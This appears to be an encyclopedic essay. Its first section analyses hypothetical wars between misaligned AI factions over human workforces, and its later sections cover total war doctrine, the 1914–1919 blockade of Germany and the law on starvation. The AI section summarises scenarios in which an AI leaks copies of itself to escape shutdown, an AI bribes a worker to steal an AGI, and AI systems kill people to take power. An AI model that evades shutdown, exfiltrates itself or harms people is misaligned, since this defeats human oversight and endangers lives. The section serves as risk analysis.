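# Human Workforces as Military Targets in a War Between Rival AI Systems

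## Why rival AI systems might attack each other's human workers

One danger that artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers discuss is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power that people cannot win back. These systems are usually described as misaligned, which means that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Many accounts of a takeover focus on a single system, but others involve several whose goals conflict with one another and with humanity's.

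Suppose that two misaligned AI systems, each controlling some territory, industry and weapons, go to war while robots still cannot do everything. Both systems rely on people to dig ore, run power stations and repair machines. An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, along with the people and machines that work for it. Most of the people in a faction would never fire a weapon, but an enemy might attack them because the faction would weaken or stop functioning without them.

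Several powerful AI systems may be more likely than one. Critch and Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that once one person can delegate a task to one AI system, others will soon copy the capability many times over. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional forecast, opens with three American companies whose systems are about a month apart in ability. A Chinese company trails them by six months and catches up by stealing a rival's model.

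### What people would supply

Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could keep running, repairing and multiplying themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such systems will exist, but both place them in the future. Until then, an AI faction would rely on people for labour, machine maintenance, legitimacy and access to compute.

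Labour here means physical work that robots do badly or not at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives as examples miners, loggers and the technicians who climb telephone poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cable. These jobs are spread around the world and must be done on site. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers an AI population would need. Cotra raised the possibility that it could live off a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras on their heads and take directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought tens of millions was closer to the right number. The number would matter in a war because a thousand workers could fit in a shelter but could also be killed by one successful strike, whereas tens of millions would be too many to hide or to kill in a single attack.

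Machines also break, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that AI systems rely on people to run power plants, make spare parts and build graphics processors, which last about five to seven years. Only a few firms can carry out each step in making new processors, and their engineers hold much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on by apprenticeship. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that AI systems could train on this knowledge in advance or recover it by trial and error. If she is wrong, a faction's maintenance staff would include a few people it could hardly replace.

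Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a system may give orders or act on their behalf, and a faction that has it does not need to force everyone to obey. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine a near future in which a strong taboo forbids advanced AI systems to do anything that affects a person without that person's consent. The systems therefore run companies through human employees, who follow instructions that robots could carry out if the law allowed it. The systems need these employees for the permission they provide. If the employees left or died, the systems would lose their accepted way of acting, even though every computer and robot still worked.

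People currently decide who may use the chips and data centres that AI systems run on. In the AI Futures Project's story, a misaligned system called Agent-4 loses its computers when the US government orders its shutdown. Agent-4 arranges for copies of itself to leak onto the internet, then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help any government that will run it on national data centres. Over a dozen governments begin to use it. Each one could give Agent-4 computing power, access to critical infrastructure and contact with officials it can manipulate.

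### The argument for striking them

From this dependence one can build an argument that a faction at war would attack its rival's workers. It needs four premises.

1. The rival's strength depends on the people who work for it.
2. Killing those people, starving them or driving them away costs less than defeating the rival's armed forces.
3. The attacker does not need the same people itself.
4. Nothing else restrains the attacker, whether law, conscience, public opinion or fear of reprisal.

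If all four hold, a faction that wants to win has a reason to attack its rival's human workers, but each of the four is open to doubt.

Each faction depends on its human workers, but losing them would take time to weaken it. A faction that loses its power station crews may soon lose its electricity, while one that loses its chip engineers could fight on for years with the chips it has, if AI Impacts is right about how long chips last. Attacking workers therefore makes sense when both sides expect a long war, or when the targets are crews whose work cannot be interrupted for long.

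Critch and Krueger provide some support for the idea that human workers are easier to disable than machines. They observe that people survive only within narrow limits of oxygen, water, temperature and food, whereas engineers already build machines that operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. They were concerned that AI might change the whole planet in ways that people could not survive, and did not discuss warfare, but the point carries over fairly well because an attacker can disable a workforce by disrupting any one of these conditions. People are not always the easiest target, though. A data centre is large, cannot move and uses a lot of power, so an attacker may find it easier to hit than several thousand technicians who go home at night. In the AI Futures Project's story, the only open attack on AI infrastructure is an Iranian drone swarm's strike on a data centre in the United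 Arab Emirates, and nobody targets the staff individually.

It is harder to judge how much restraint an AI system would show. Laws, voters and allies restrain governments at war, though unevenly, and a misaligned AI system may face none of these constraints. It might still care slightly about humans. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks this is more likely than not, and that it could be enough to make an AI system spare people when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. He doubts that it would be enough when killing them helps the system take or keep power. In a war, killing a rival's workers would serve that purpose, so slight care for humans would give them little protection.

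### The argument that usefulness protects

The same dependence on human workers also supports the opposing argument, because a faction that needs its workers has a reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts calls the murder of all humans suicide for an AI system that cannot yet maintain itself. Greenblatt acknowledges that an AI system might kill fewer people to keep human allies through a transitional period. A faction that reasons this way will feed its workers, disperse them, build shelters and put air defences around them, and each of these measures makes an attack harder.

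That protection covers only the patron's own people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies are at war with governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens against people everywhere while keeping a vaccine for its employees. The company also hopes to bargain with the vaccine, but this fails.

The attacker, too, may gain more from a living worker than from a dead one. An engineer who can restart a chip plant can do so for either side, and each expert whom a faction captures is one whom its enemy loses. AI Impacts finds that an AI system would have difficulty enslaving or persuading the people whose skills it lacks, because it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, across many countries. A faction at war would have a smaller task, since it gains from every defection. It could also compete for its rival's human supporters without violence, as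 a government does in the AI Futures Project's story. When governments start to host the AI system Agent-4, the United States offers 15% of its AI-relevant compute to countries that let inspectors into their data centres, and threatens the hosts with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats.

Some workers would serve both sides. If two factions get their chips from the same few plants, neither can kill the plants' workers without harming itself, unless it has a stockpile of chips that its enemy lacks. A faction that attacks its enemy's workers also has to expect reprisals against any of its own.

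Finally, the factions may prefer not to fight. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* the two misaligned systems join forces as soon as they make contact. Later they judge that they would probably lose an all-out war against the third system, which is aligned with its developers, and they know that it wants to avoid the deaths such a war would cause. All three agree to a settlement in which one misaligned system gets half of outer space, the other gets a quarter, and the aligned system looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The only open fighting is the drone strike and a limited American reprisal.

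Both arguments accept that workers matter, but they differ on what an attacker can do with them. A faction that can occupy the place where the workers live, or win them over, does better to take them for itself. If it can only strike them with missiles or drones, or starve them, it cannot take them but can still deny the enemy their labor. The AI system they work for protects them only as long as it needs them.

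### What AI researchers have predicted

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called conflict between AI systems "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover". He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post arguing that an AI system indifferent to people would kill them for the energy and matter it could extract from the Earth and from them, and to stop them from building a competitor. Christiano thought the argument from resources was weak. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%, and guessed that keeping the planet habitable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month. A system without competitors would lose almost nothing by that delay. In a war, however, the side that expands a couple of days sooner may end up with a much bigger share of all resources, so neither side can risk slowing down for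 humanity's sake or leaving people in possession of things it could use.

In Christiano's account, people die because AI systems act in haste and seize resources. The victims are in the way or own something useful, whomever they work for. He does not describe one AI system killing another's workers to weaken it. He comes closer when he says that killing most humans might be the easiest way to prevail in a conflict, especially for weak AI systems, and that such systems might carry out threats to make people back down. But the opponent in that conflict is humanity. His comment is a reason to expect a war between AI systems to be deadly for bystanders, and only indirectly a reason to expect attacks on workforces.

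The post's author replied that he did not expect long fights over resources. He thought a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage, and so end such a conflict quickly, more easily than Christiano believed. If he is right, a war of attrition against workers would never start. Greenblatt, whose rough guess is that a takeover would kill about half of all living people, agrees with Christiano at least in part. He thinks slight care for humanity would not be enough to save it if AI systems that cannot coordinate were in an industrial race.

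Critch and Tsimerman come closest to a story in which a workforce takes sides. A social media company's AI system decides to avoid being shut down. It uses a robot carrying a bag of cash to bribe and frighten an employee of another firm into handing over a copy of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system better than humans at all essential economic work. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of humanity, though less than half, accept them as a government because they would rather ally with a rising power than oppose it. Among them are the employees of the robotics company that built the machines, who know what the technology can do. A world war follows between people who accept the new rulers and those who reject them. A large part of humanity dies, and the side with AGI help wins. The survivors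 live pleasantly for a time, while the AI systems quietly build enough robots to run an economy without them. The systems then begin to use the biosphere, including people, as building material and fuel.

The robotics employees choose their patron for a reason that real workers might have, and they lose their protection once they are no longer needed. But the two AI systems in the story are allies, not rivals. Their enemies are other people, and Critch and Tsimerman do not say that anyone singled out the robotics employees as targets. They wrote the story as one of several possibilities, to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They describe a possible sequence of events without estimating how likely any of them is.

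### Evidence by analogy

No war between AI systems has taken place, so the evidence on how rival systems would treat each other's human workers comes from analogy. Freitas-Groff (2023) faced the same difficulty in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* when he looked for a starting estimate of the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AGI, which also has no precedent. He used reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to the new one to serve as a first guide.

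The closest parallel to attacks on an AI system's human workforce is war between industrial states. Such states have depended on people far from the front for weapons, food, fuel and repairs. Their enemies have often been able to reach those people, and their governments have had reasons to protect them. The parallel is weakest for the attacker, because the people who gave the orders in these wars belonged to societies that would still need workers afterward. An AI faction might have no human commanders and no need for human workers after the war.

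The cases are relevant to different premises. Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914, Britain bombed the homes of German workers from 1942, and the United States burned Japanese cities in 1945. These campaigns can show whether attacking a workforce took fewer resources than beating an army, and how much it weakened the enemy. Germany's use of forced labour in the Second World War is an example of capturing workers, and moving factories and their workers out of an enemy's reach is an example of a patron protecting what it needs. The legal status of munitions workers is relevant to restraint. Assassinations have targeted scientists and engineers, who are few and hard to replace, much like the staff of a chip plant. Software that picks out individuals, such as Lavender, an Israeli system that selected human targets by algorithm, reduces the resources needed to attack people one at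 a time. The strikes on data centres in 2026 hit compute itself, which makes their targets the closest to those in the scenario.

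## How total war doctrine turned workers into targets

During the First World War, most people in the warring countries worked in factories, mines and farms far from the front, where an enemy army could not reach them without first breaking through the trenches. Over the next two decades, some writers and air staffs argued that aircraft had ended this protection, and that an air force should attack the workers as well as the army they supplied, or even instead of it. They were developing the idea of total war, in which a state mobilises its whole society and the enemy treats that society as part of the fighting force.

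### From the front line to the factory

In Britain the idea gained ground after German Gotha bombers attacked London on 13 June and 7 July 1917. *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (Robertson, 1998) describes a government in panic, with politicians convinced that the public would lose the will to fight if the raids went on. That year a committee under the South African general Jan Smuts predicted that the destruction of industrial and populous centres might become the main business of war, with armies and navies secondary. By January 1918, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the British General Staff was proposing to bomb important German cities until it had destroyed them completely or at least shattered the morale of the workers living there. It also expected the raids to hold back German industry.

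Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, turned such proposals into a theory. During the war he had wanted to send 500 aircraft against Austrian cities, and the army had jailed him for a year for criticising its leaders. In *The Command of the Air* (1921) and an essay of 1928, he described armies and navies as armour that had protected the nation behind them until aircraft could fly over it. Gunners had to destroy the enemy's artillery one battery at a time, but a bomber could destroy the factory that built the guns. Douhet also wrote that troops might hold their ground after losing half or two-thirds of their men, but that workers "will melt away after the first losses". The nearest he came to evidence for this was the Italian city of Treviso, whose people had left long before all of the war's 80 tons of bombs had fallen on it.

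Douhet gave two reasons for ignoring the line between soldiers and civilians. In 1921 he wrote that all citizens would become combatants because enemy aircraft could reach all of them. This argument is weak, since a child within range of a bomber is in danger without fighting anyone. His second reason, in 1928, was that everybody takes part in a modern war, including the soldier with his gun, the woman loading shells, the farmer growing wheat and the scientist in his laboratory. Most of the later argument about attacking workers concerns whether this claim about people's contributions is true and whether it matters.

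Erich Ludendorff reached a similar view from the losing side. He had directed Germany's war effort with Paul von Hindenburg from 1916 to 1918, and he blamed the defeat largely on a collapse at home. In *Der totale Krieg* ("Total War", 1935) he argued that modern war is directed at peoples as well as armies, that an army is only as strong as the unity of the people behind it, and that the state should therefore organise all national life for war. He was mostly concerned with keeping his own population united, but anyone who believed that Germany had lost because its home front collapsed also had a reason to attack an enemy's home front in the next war.

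Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) for most of the 1920s, made this official thinking in Britain, although according to *Trenchard and Slessor* he often relied on staff writers to express his ideas. He had reason to like it because the army and navy wanted to abolish the RAF as a separate service, and a force that could win wars on its own was harder to abolish. In 1919, as Robertson records, Trenchard wrote that the RAF must prepare for long-distance operations against an enemy's "main source of supply" and its naval ports. In a May 1928 memorandum to the other service chiefs, he went further and argued that an air force could defeat a nation without first defeating its army, by bombing the centres of production, transport and communication.

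In the memorandum, Trenchard accepted that bombing a city only to terrorise its civilians was illegitimate. But he considered it legitimate to frighten munitions workers into staying away from work, or dockers into leaving a ship half loaded, because the fear followed from a lawful attack on a factory or a dock. Sir George Milne, the head of the army, replied that in plain English the doctrine meant unrestricted war on the enemy's civilian population.

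A lawyer could defend Trenchard's distinction if munitions workers were not ordinary civilians, and J. M. Spaight thought they were not. Airminded's *J. M. Spaight*, a page on a website about the history of air power, describes him as the most prolific British writer on the subject in the first half of the twentieth century. He was a civil servant with legal training who had never been a pilot or a soldier. Spaight put munitions workers in a class between civilian and combatant. They did not fight, but they did warlike work and so could not claim the full protection of people who had nothing to do with the war. The exception seemed narrow, since it covered Douhet's woman loading shells but not his farmer.

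The exception did not stay narrow, partly because bombers could not hit their targets accurately. During the Second World War, in a passage quoted in Airminded's *Volcanic warfare — II*, Spaight accepted that wrecking a submarine plant meant wrecking a substantial part of the town around it, which he called deplorable. Historians usually describe British bombing as widening slowly from single factories to whole cities after precise attacks had failed. Thin (2008), in *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, rejects that account, arguing that the RAF had intended to bomb cities since 1917 and hid the intention in ambiguous language because no air force could openly recommend bombing civilians in the 1920s and 1930s. Thin admits that his archival work was brief and that he speculates in places, but the General Staff's proposal of January 1918 supports his argument, and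 Trenchard's formula could cover a raid on either a factory or the streets where its workers lived.

### Two theories of how bombing workers wins a war

The RAF's official historians defined strategic bombing as direct attack on an enemy state to deprive it of "the means or the will" to continue (quoted in Thin). *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape's study of twentieth-century air campaigns, separates these aims into two strategies, denial and punishment. Denial convinces a government that it can no longer achieve its aims by fighting, for example because its army is running out of shells. Punishment hurts civilians until they, or a government that cares about their suffering, would rather give up. Attacks on workers can serve both strategies, by stopping them from producing and by making them want the war to end.

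A woman fills shells at a munitions works, and a man across the street runs a bakery that sends half its bread to the local barracks. An air force that relies on denial considers what each of them produces and how easily someone else could produce it. The shell-filler matters more than the baker, but a foreman could probably train her replacement in a few weeks, so the attacker would do better to destroy the filling machinery or target the few people who can repair it. Killing the baker achieves very little, because the army can get bread from another town and the government can cut civilian rations before the army's.

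If the air force relies on punishment, civilians' jobs make no difference. A pensioner is then as good a target as a worker who fills shells, and children may be better ones. *World police for world peace* (2009) quotes a 1932 speech in which Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, described punishment. He said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

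The two theories also predict different events. If denial is working, output should fall in line with the damage to plants, power and transport, and the army should run short once it has used up its stocks, whether or not the workers are frightened. If punishment is working, there should be absenteeism, unrest and demands for peace, and the government might give in while its army still has plenty of ammunition. Unlike denial, punishment also requires that frightened workers have some way to make their government stop, or that the government care enough about them to stop without pressure.

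Trenchard and Douhet combined punishment and denial. Workers who "melt away" have lost their nerve, which sounds like punishment, but they leave an empty factory, which is denial. This combination was attractive because a bomb that missed the factory was still useful if it frightened the people who worked there. The British "dehousing" plan of 1942 also combined the two, aiming at workers' homes to reduce production. Combining them also made failure hard to detect, because when output held up, an air staff could still claim that morale was cracking. There was little evidence behind the trust in bombing's effect on morale. A book review on the air power website Balloons to Drones discusses the claim, associated with Trenchard, that this effect outweighed the material effect by twenty to one. For many students of air power, the figure has come to represent how fanciful the doctrine was.

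American airmen tried to rely on denial alone. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, planned from 1938 to cripple an enemy's war effort by hitting selected industrial targets, without trying to break civilian morale. Many Americans disliked the idea of bombing civilians into submission. But General Henry Arnold, who led the Army's air forces, wrote in 1941 that the most economical way to force a big city to submit was to destroy the power stations that lit it. Those stations also supplied people's homes, so even a plan based on denial could make a whole city suffer.

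Pape concluded that punishment from the air almost never made governments concede, while denial sometimes did. Bombed civilians tended to become passive or angry with the attacker, and states were able to keep control of them. In his introduction to a 2019 edition of Douhet, Melvin Deaile also says that populations in the Second World War were more resilient than Douhet and Trenchard had imagined. According to an earlier introduction to the same book, Douhet vastly overestimated what a ton of bombs could destroy and hardly considered which targets to choose, a serious gap in a theory that relied partly on denial.

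### Whether working for a war makes a person a fair target

Douhet also argued on moral grounds that a war that reached everyone would end quickly and so kill fewer people. He pointed out that submarines had killed about 17,000 people in the First World War, while weapons that everyone considered civilised had killed millions. He asked why people wept over a few women and children killed in an air raid but were unmoved by thousands of dead soldiers, whose lives were worth as much. Many of those soldiers were conscripts with no more choice than the workers who filled shells. But the argument depends on his prediction that workers would give way after the first losses. If they keep working, the attacks only add their deaths to those of the soldiers.

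The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe denied that such a calculation could settle the matter. She wrote *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956) after failing to stop Oxford from giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She agreed that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender. But she called the bombing murder because it killed innocent people as a means to an end. She also mocked the wartime teaching that war was "indivisible", so that even buying a postage stamp or cooking a meal contributed to the war effort. She supposed that children and the old must have contributed by cheering up the munitions workers. In 1945 an American intelligence officer took the same teaching to its limit by declaring that Japan had no civilians.

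Anscombe used "innocent" to mean "not harming", whatever a person's private guilt. In a war, the innocent are those who neither fight nor supply the fighters with the means of fighting. A farmer whose wheat may feed the troops is innocent in this sense, and so is a baker, but a worker who fills shells is not, even if the state conscripted her and she hates the war. Anscombe allowed attacks on munitions factories that were certain to kill some innocent people, provided that the attacker took as much care as possible. She did not allow an attack if the attacker could hit the factory only by aiming at an area full of innocent people. She replied to the objection that nobody can draw an exact line by saying that some cases are clearly on one side of it.

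Anscombe left open whether an attacker may bomb the shell-filler at night. She thought it permissible to attack a camp of sleeping soldiers, because a soldier's role is harmful even while he sleeps. If a harmful role is enough, an attacker could also bomb the shell-filler in her bed. Michael Walzer answered this in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which separates those who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. He argued that munitions workers are partly like soldiers, and only while they are making munitions, so an attacker may strike them in the factory but not at home. An attacker may not target the baker in either place, because soldiers would need bread even if there were no war.

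A starving army cannot fight any more than an unarmed one can, so if contributing to the war is what matters, it is hard to see why munitions workers should be fair targets and bakers should not. Cécile Fabre takes this objection seriously in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009). Accepting it does not force anyone back to Douhet's view, because one can treat the two workers alike by saying either that both are fair targets or that neither does enough to be one. For Fabre, a person's liability to attack, meaning the loss of the right not to be attacked, depends on how much that person contributes to a wrongful threat, and a single worker among thousands usually contributes very little.

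Jeff McMahan's *Individual Liability in War* defends the view that the same rules apply to killing in war as to self-defence and the defence of others outside it. It follows that the two sides do not have equal rights to attack each other. If the town is resisting an unjust invasion, the shell-filler has done nothing to lose her right to life, and bombing her is wrong even while she is filling shells. If the town belongs to the invader, her liability depends on how responsible she is for the injustice. A seventeen-year-old conscript who believes the newspapers may bear very little responsibility. The baker might bear more if he campaigned for the invasion to win the army's business.

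Both philosophers rely on the idea that some contributions are too small to count. Carolina Sartorio, writing on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2020), objects that causation does not come in degrees. On her view, a worker's act either is a cause of a death or is not, so a worker cannot be protected because her share in making a shell was small. Lars Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that a person can be liable to defensive harm without having caused a threat. If he is right, the shell-filler cannot defend herself by pointing out that her shells never left the depot. These objections make it harder to explain why most workers are protected, though neither restores the claim that everyone in a country at war is a combatant. Justice Everywhere's *Introduction* to the same debate says that philosophers have rarely checked their claims about war against good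 theories of causation.

McMahan's approach is also difficult to apply from the air. A bomber crew doesn't know who campaigned for the war and who had no choice, and its bombs kill everyone in the building. Walzer's rule is easier to follow, because the crew only has to tell a factory from a row of houses. The modern law of war relies on a similar visible difference, since it allows an attack on a munitions factory while the people who work there remain civilians.

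## The blockade of Germany, 1914 to 1919, and starvation as a weapon

A navy that stops a grain ship cannot know whether soldiers or civilians would have eaten the grain. Britain and its allies cut off much of Germany's imported food from 1914 to 1919. Several hundred thousand German civilians died of hunger-related diseases in those years, though historians disagree about how many of these deaths the blockade caused.

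### How food for civilians became a target

Contraband is cargo that a country at war may seize from neutral ships because it would help the enemy fight. Frei (2013), in *Great Britain, Contraband and Future Maritime Conflict (1885–1916)*, describes the two classes in the British naval manual of 1888. Absolute contraband, such as arms and uniforms, had only a military use. Conditional contraband, such as coal and food, was mostly for civilians, and a navy could seize it only if it was on its way to the enemy's forces. Britain imported much of its food, so it had good reason to defend this rule. It protested in 1885 when France, then at war with China, declared rice contraband.

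In the autumn of 1914 the British government did not intend to starve German civilians, according to the historian Alan Kramer (*Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, 1914-1918-online, 2020). Its first orders nevertheless made food easier to seize. They applied the doctrine of continuous voyage, under which goods are judged by their final destination, to conditional contraband. The navy could now stop food bound for a neutral port if the ship's papers named no recipient, or named one in enemy territory, as an Allied statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war* explains. Under an order in The London Gazette, ships carrying conditional contraband to a neutral country's ports also lost their immunity from capture if the foreign secretary found that Germany was supplying its forces through that country.

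In January 1915 the German government took control of the country's grain and flour. The Spectator (1915) reported that the British Foreign Office said this created a new situation and that it would send the *Wilhelmina*, an American ship carrying food to Germany, before a prize court, which rules on captured cargoes. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, explained why in a note to the United States, printed in the Morning Oregonian (1915). He argued that the reason for treating civilian food differently "disappears when the distinction between the civil population and the armed forces itself disappears". In a country as thoroughly organised for war as Germany, he wrote, the army would requisition whatever it needed, including food imported for civilians.

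Germany replied that its decree exempted grain and flour imported after 31 January, and offered to let American consuls supervise their distribution. The offer did not fully answer Grey, because imported flour eaten by civilians in Hamburg would leave more German flour for the army. But Grey's argument also implied, though he did not mention it, that if the army took what it needed first, stopping food at sea would leave the soldiers fed and take bread from everyone else.

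Britain and France took the last step in March 1915, when they decided to stop all goods going to or coming from Germany, whether or not they were contraband. Germany had already declared the seas around Britain a war zone in which its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. The Allied statement called the result of the decision "in effect a blockade".

British ministers avoided the word "blockade" in public because the law required a blockading navy to patrol outside the enemy's ports. The American ambassador in London warned Grey that keeping food from non-combatants would make a bad impression in the United States, according to U.S. State Department records. Grey thought his earlier notes had justified the policy.

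Food still reached Germany through its neutral neighbours, which sold Germany their own produce and replaced it with imports from overseas. In the first half of 1916, food worth five million gold marks arrived from the Netherlands every day. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that without this food Germany would have lost the war early that year. By autumn Britain had persuaded the Dutch to limit these sales. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and soon placed an almost total embargo on trade with the Netherlands, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing.

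### How much of the hunger the blockade caused

In December 1914, a German commission of food experts calculated that the country imported about 20% of its calories and 42% of its fats, and concluded that Germans could get through a war of many years by changing their diet. By the "turnip winter" of 1916 to 1917, potatoes had run so short that people in the cities were eating swedes, a watery root normally fed to animals.

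Kramer thinks Germany's own decisions probably reduced its food supply more than the Allies did. The army took two-thirds of male farm workers and many of the horses. In Westphalia, the area planted with potatoes fell by 31% over the war, and the area planted with wheat fell by 32%. The government also set maximum prices for food, so farmers sold it illegally, ate it themselves or fed it to their animals. Hunger was worst in Berlin and the industrial Ruhr, while many country districts had enough food. Supplies were slightly better in 1918 than in the turnip winter, although the blockade was almost complete by then.

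Kramer also argues that much of what Germans called the blockade was their enemies' refusal to sell to them. Almost half of Germany's imported oilseeds had come from the British Empire, and Britain could stop those sales without naval patrols. The argument is weaker for wheat, because the United States had supplied about two-fifths of Germany's wheat imports in 1913 and stayed neutral until 1917. Without the Allied navies, Germany could have kept buying American grain if it could pay. Bethmann Hollweg's remark also suggests that imports mattered a great deal to a country with so little to spare. The blockade made food scarcer, and German policy largely determined which Germans went without it.

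Estimates of the deaths reflect the same dispute. In December 1918, while the blockade was still in force, the Reich Health Office published an estimate of 762,796 civilian deaths above the number expected in peacetime and blamed all of them on the blockade. A German study of 1928 attributed 424,000 civilian deaths to the war and about 200,000 more to influenza. The historian Jay Winter later estimated 478,500. The Health Office had also left out influenza, so the epidemic does not explain why its figure was so much higher. These totals depend on how many people would have died without the war, and even a correct total could not separate the effects of the blockade from those of hoarding or bad rationing.

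Children's heights and weights provide evidence of hunger that does not depend on a death count. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed about 590,000 measurements that school doctors and teachers made between 1914 and 1924. She compared children across years, adjusting for age, sex, region and type of school, which served as a guide to social class. Children in 1918 were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than those in 1914. Weight responds faster than height to a change in diet, and it was lowest in 1919, when children were 0.57 kilograms lighter than before the war.

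Cox takes these results as support for the German claim that the blockade seriously harmed children. They are strong evidence of deprivation but cannot show its cause, because she had no comparable group of German children living outside the blockade. Some of her findings also fit Kramer's account. Between 1917 and 1918, working-class children fell further behind their pre-war standard while upper- and middle-class children recovered a little, and Cox suspects that richer families were buying food on the black market.

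### Rationing by usefulness

The German authorities fed the army first, and its combat troops did not suffer serious malnutrition. Heavy labourers and pregnant women received extra fat. Cox adds that factory workers, particularly in the arms industry, had larger rations and sometimes ate at work. Their children did not benefit enough to keep growing normally. Teenage boys fell further behind than teenage girls, possibly because families divided food equally although growing boys needed about a third more.

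People the war economy did not need had the least protection. Asylum patients lived on what the institution gave them and could not queue for food or buy it illegally. The historian Heinz Faulstich estimated that about 70,000 of them died of hunger and its effects during the war.

This way of sharing out food made the blockade a poor weapon against German war production. Iron production in October 1918 was 60% of its level in early 1914, but Kramer blames this mostly on a shortage of workers and fuel. By August 1916 two-thirds of the industry's original workforce was at the front. He also finds that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to end the war, which contradicts Ludendorff's claim that the home front had collapsed. Shortages of oil and rubber, which the Allies also withheld, did more to weaken the army.

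Germany had no more success when it tried to starve Britain. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff predicted in December 1916 that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would cause hunger and riots and force Britain to make peace. German submarines sank about 630,000 tons a month in the first four months of the campaign that followed. In response, Britain sent merchant ships in escorted convoys, ploughed up more land and rationed food, and it kept fighting.

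The Allies kept blockading Germany after the armistice of November 1918 to prevent it from rearming and to make it accept the peace terms. They eased the blockade in March 1919 and lifted it in July, after Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles. German workers were no longer supplying an army at the front, so hunger now served mainly to put pressure on their government. The German authorities shared the blame, since the army was holding one and a half million tons of food while families in the cities went hungry.

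The siege of Leningrad during the Second World War caused a famine, and people's chances of surviving it depended on their ration cards. German forces cut the city's land routes in September 1941, and Hitler decided to starve the city instead of storming it. From 20 November to 25 December, the Soviet authorities gave front-line soldiers 500 grams of bread a day and most factory workers 250 grams. Office workers, children and adult dependants, including pensioners and housewives, received 125 grams. Bakers had mixed cellulose and other fillers into the flour.

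During the siege of Leningrad, a worker's card entitled its holder to twice as much bread as a pensioner's, and people tried to find factory jobs to obtain one. But 250 grams a day could not sustain an adult doing physical work in a Russian winter, and many workers starved too. Most estimates of civilian deaths during the siege lie between about 600,000 and one million. The authorities gave useful people more food than others, but when there was too little for everyone, the extra bread often delayed starvation more than it prevented it.

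### The law against starvation

In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg ruled that an army could lawfully starve a besieged city. It was trying Wilhelm von Leeb, who had commanded the German forces outside Leningrad. The tribunal also accepted that a commander could fire on fleeing civilians to drive them back inside. The judges regretted this but said they had to apply the law as it stood. The victors had used similar methods, and the United States had called its mining of Japanese waters in 1945 Operation Starvation.

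States changed the rule in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 54 forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids an attacker to destroy or remove crops, food stores, drinking water and other things that civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deny them that sustenance. An exception covers food that only the enemy's armed forces will eat, so the article still protects food for civilians who work in munitions factories. Grey's argument fails under this rule, because a cargo that an army might requisition is not food for soldiers alone.

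It is less clear how far the article limits a naval blockade, because another provision of the protocol leaves most of the law of war at sea unchanged. Intent is also hard to prove, since an attacker can claim that it wants to weaken an army and that civilian hunger is a side effect. In 2018 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemns the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and asks the Secretary-General to alert the council when a conflict threatens to cause famine, but does not create a court to punish offenders.

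The International Criminal Court can prosecute starvation as a war crime. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Hindustan Times' *Over France, into Manhattan* reports that the charges include using starvation as a method of warfare in Gaza between October 2023 and May 2024. Netanyahu denies the charges, and Israel denies committing war crimes. Israeli officials have also argued that Hamas, which governed Gaza, took aid for its fighters. Grey made a similar argument about German grain.

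Most of the legal dispute so far has been about whether the ICC may hear the case. Israel is not a member, and the judges based their jurisdiction on the membership of Palestine, where the alleged crimes took place. The JNS opinion article *The court that forgot the law* objects that Palestine's statehood is contested, and that the Palestinian Authority could not pass on a power to try Israelis that it never had. *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (Tehran Times, 2026) reports that two Israeli appeals, including one against the court's jurisdiction, were still pending in September 2026. It quotes deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan telling CNN that the case was proceeding.

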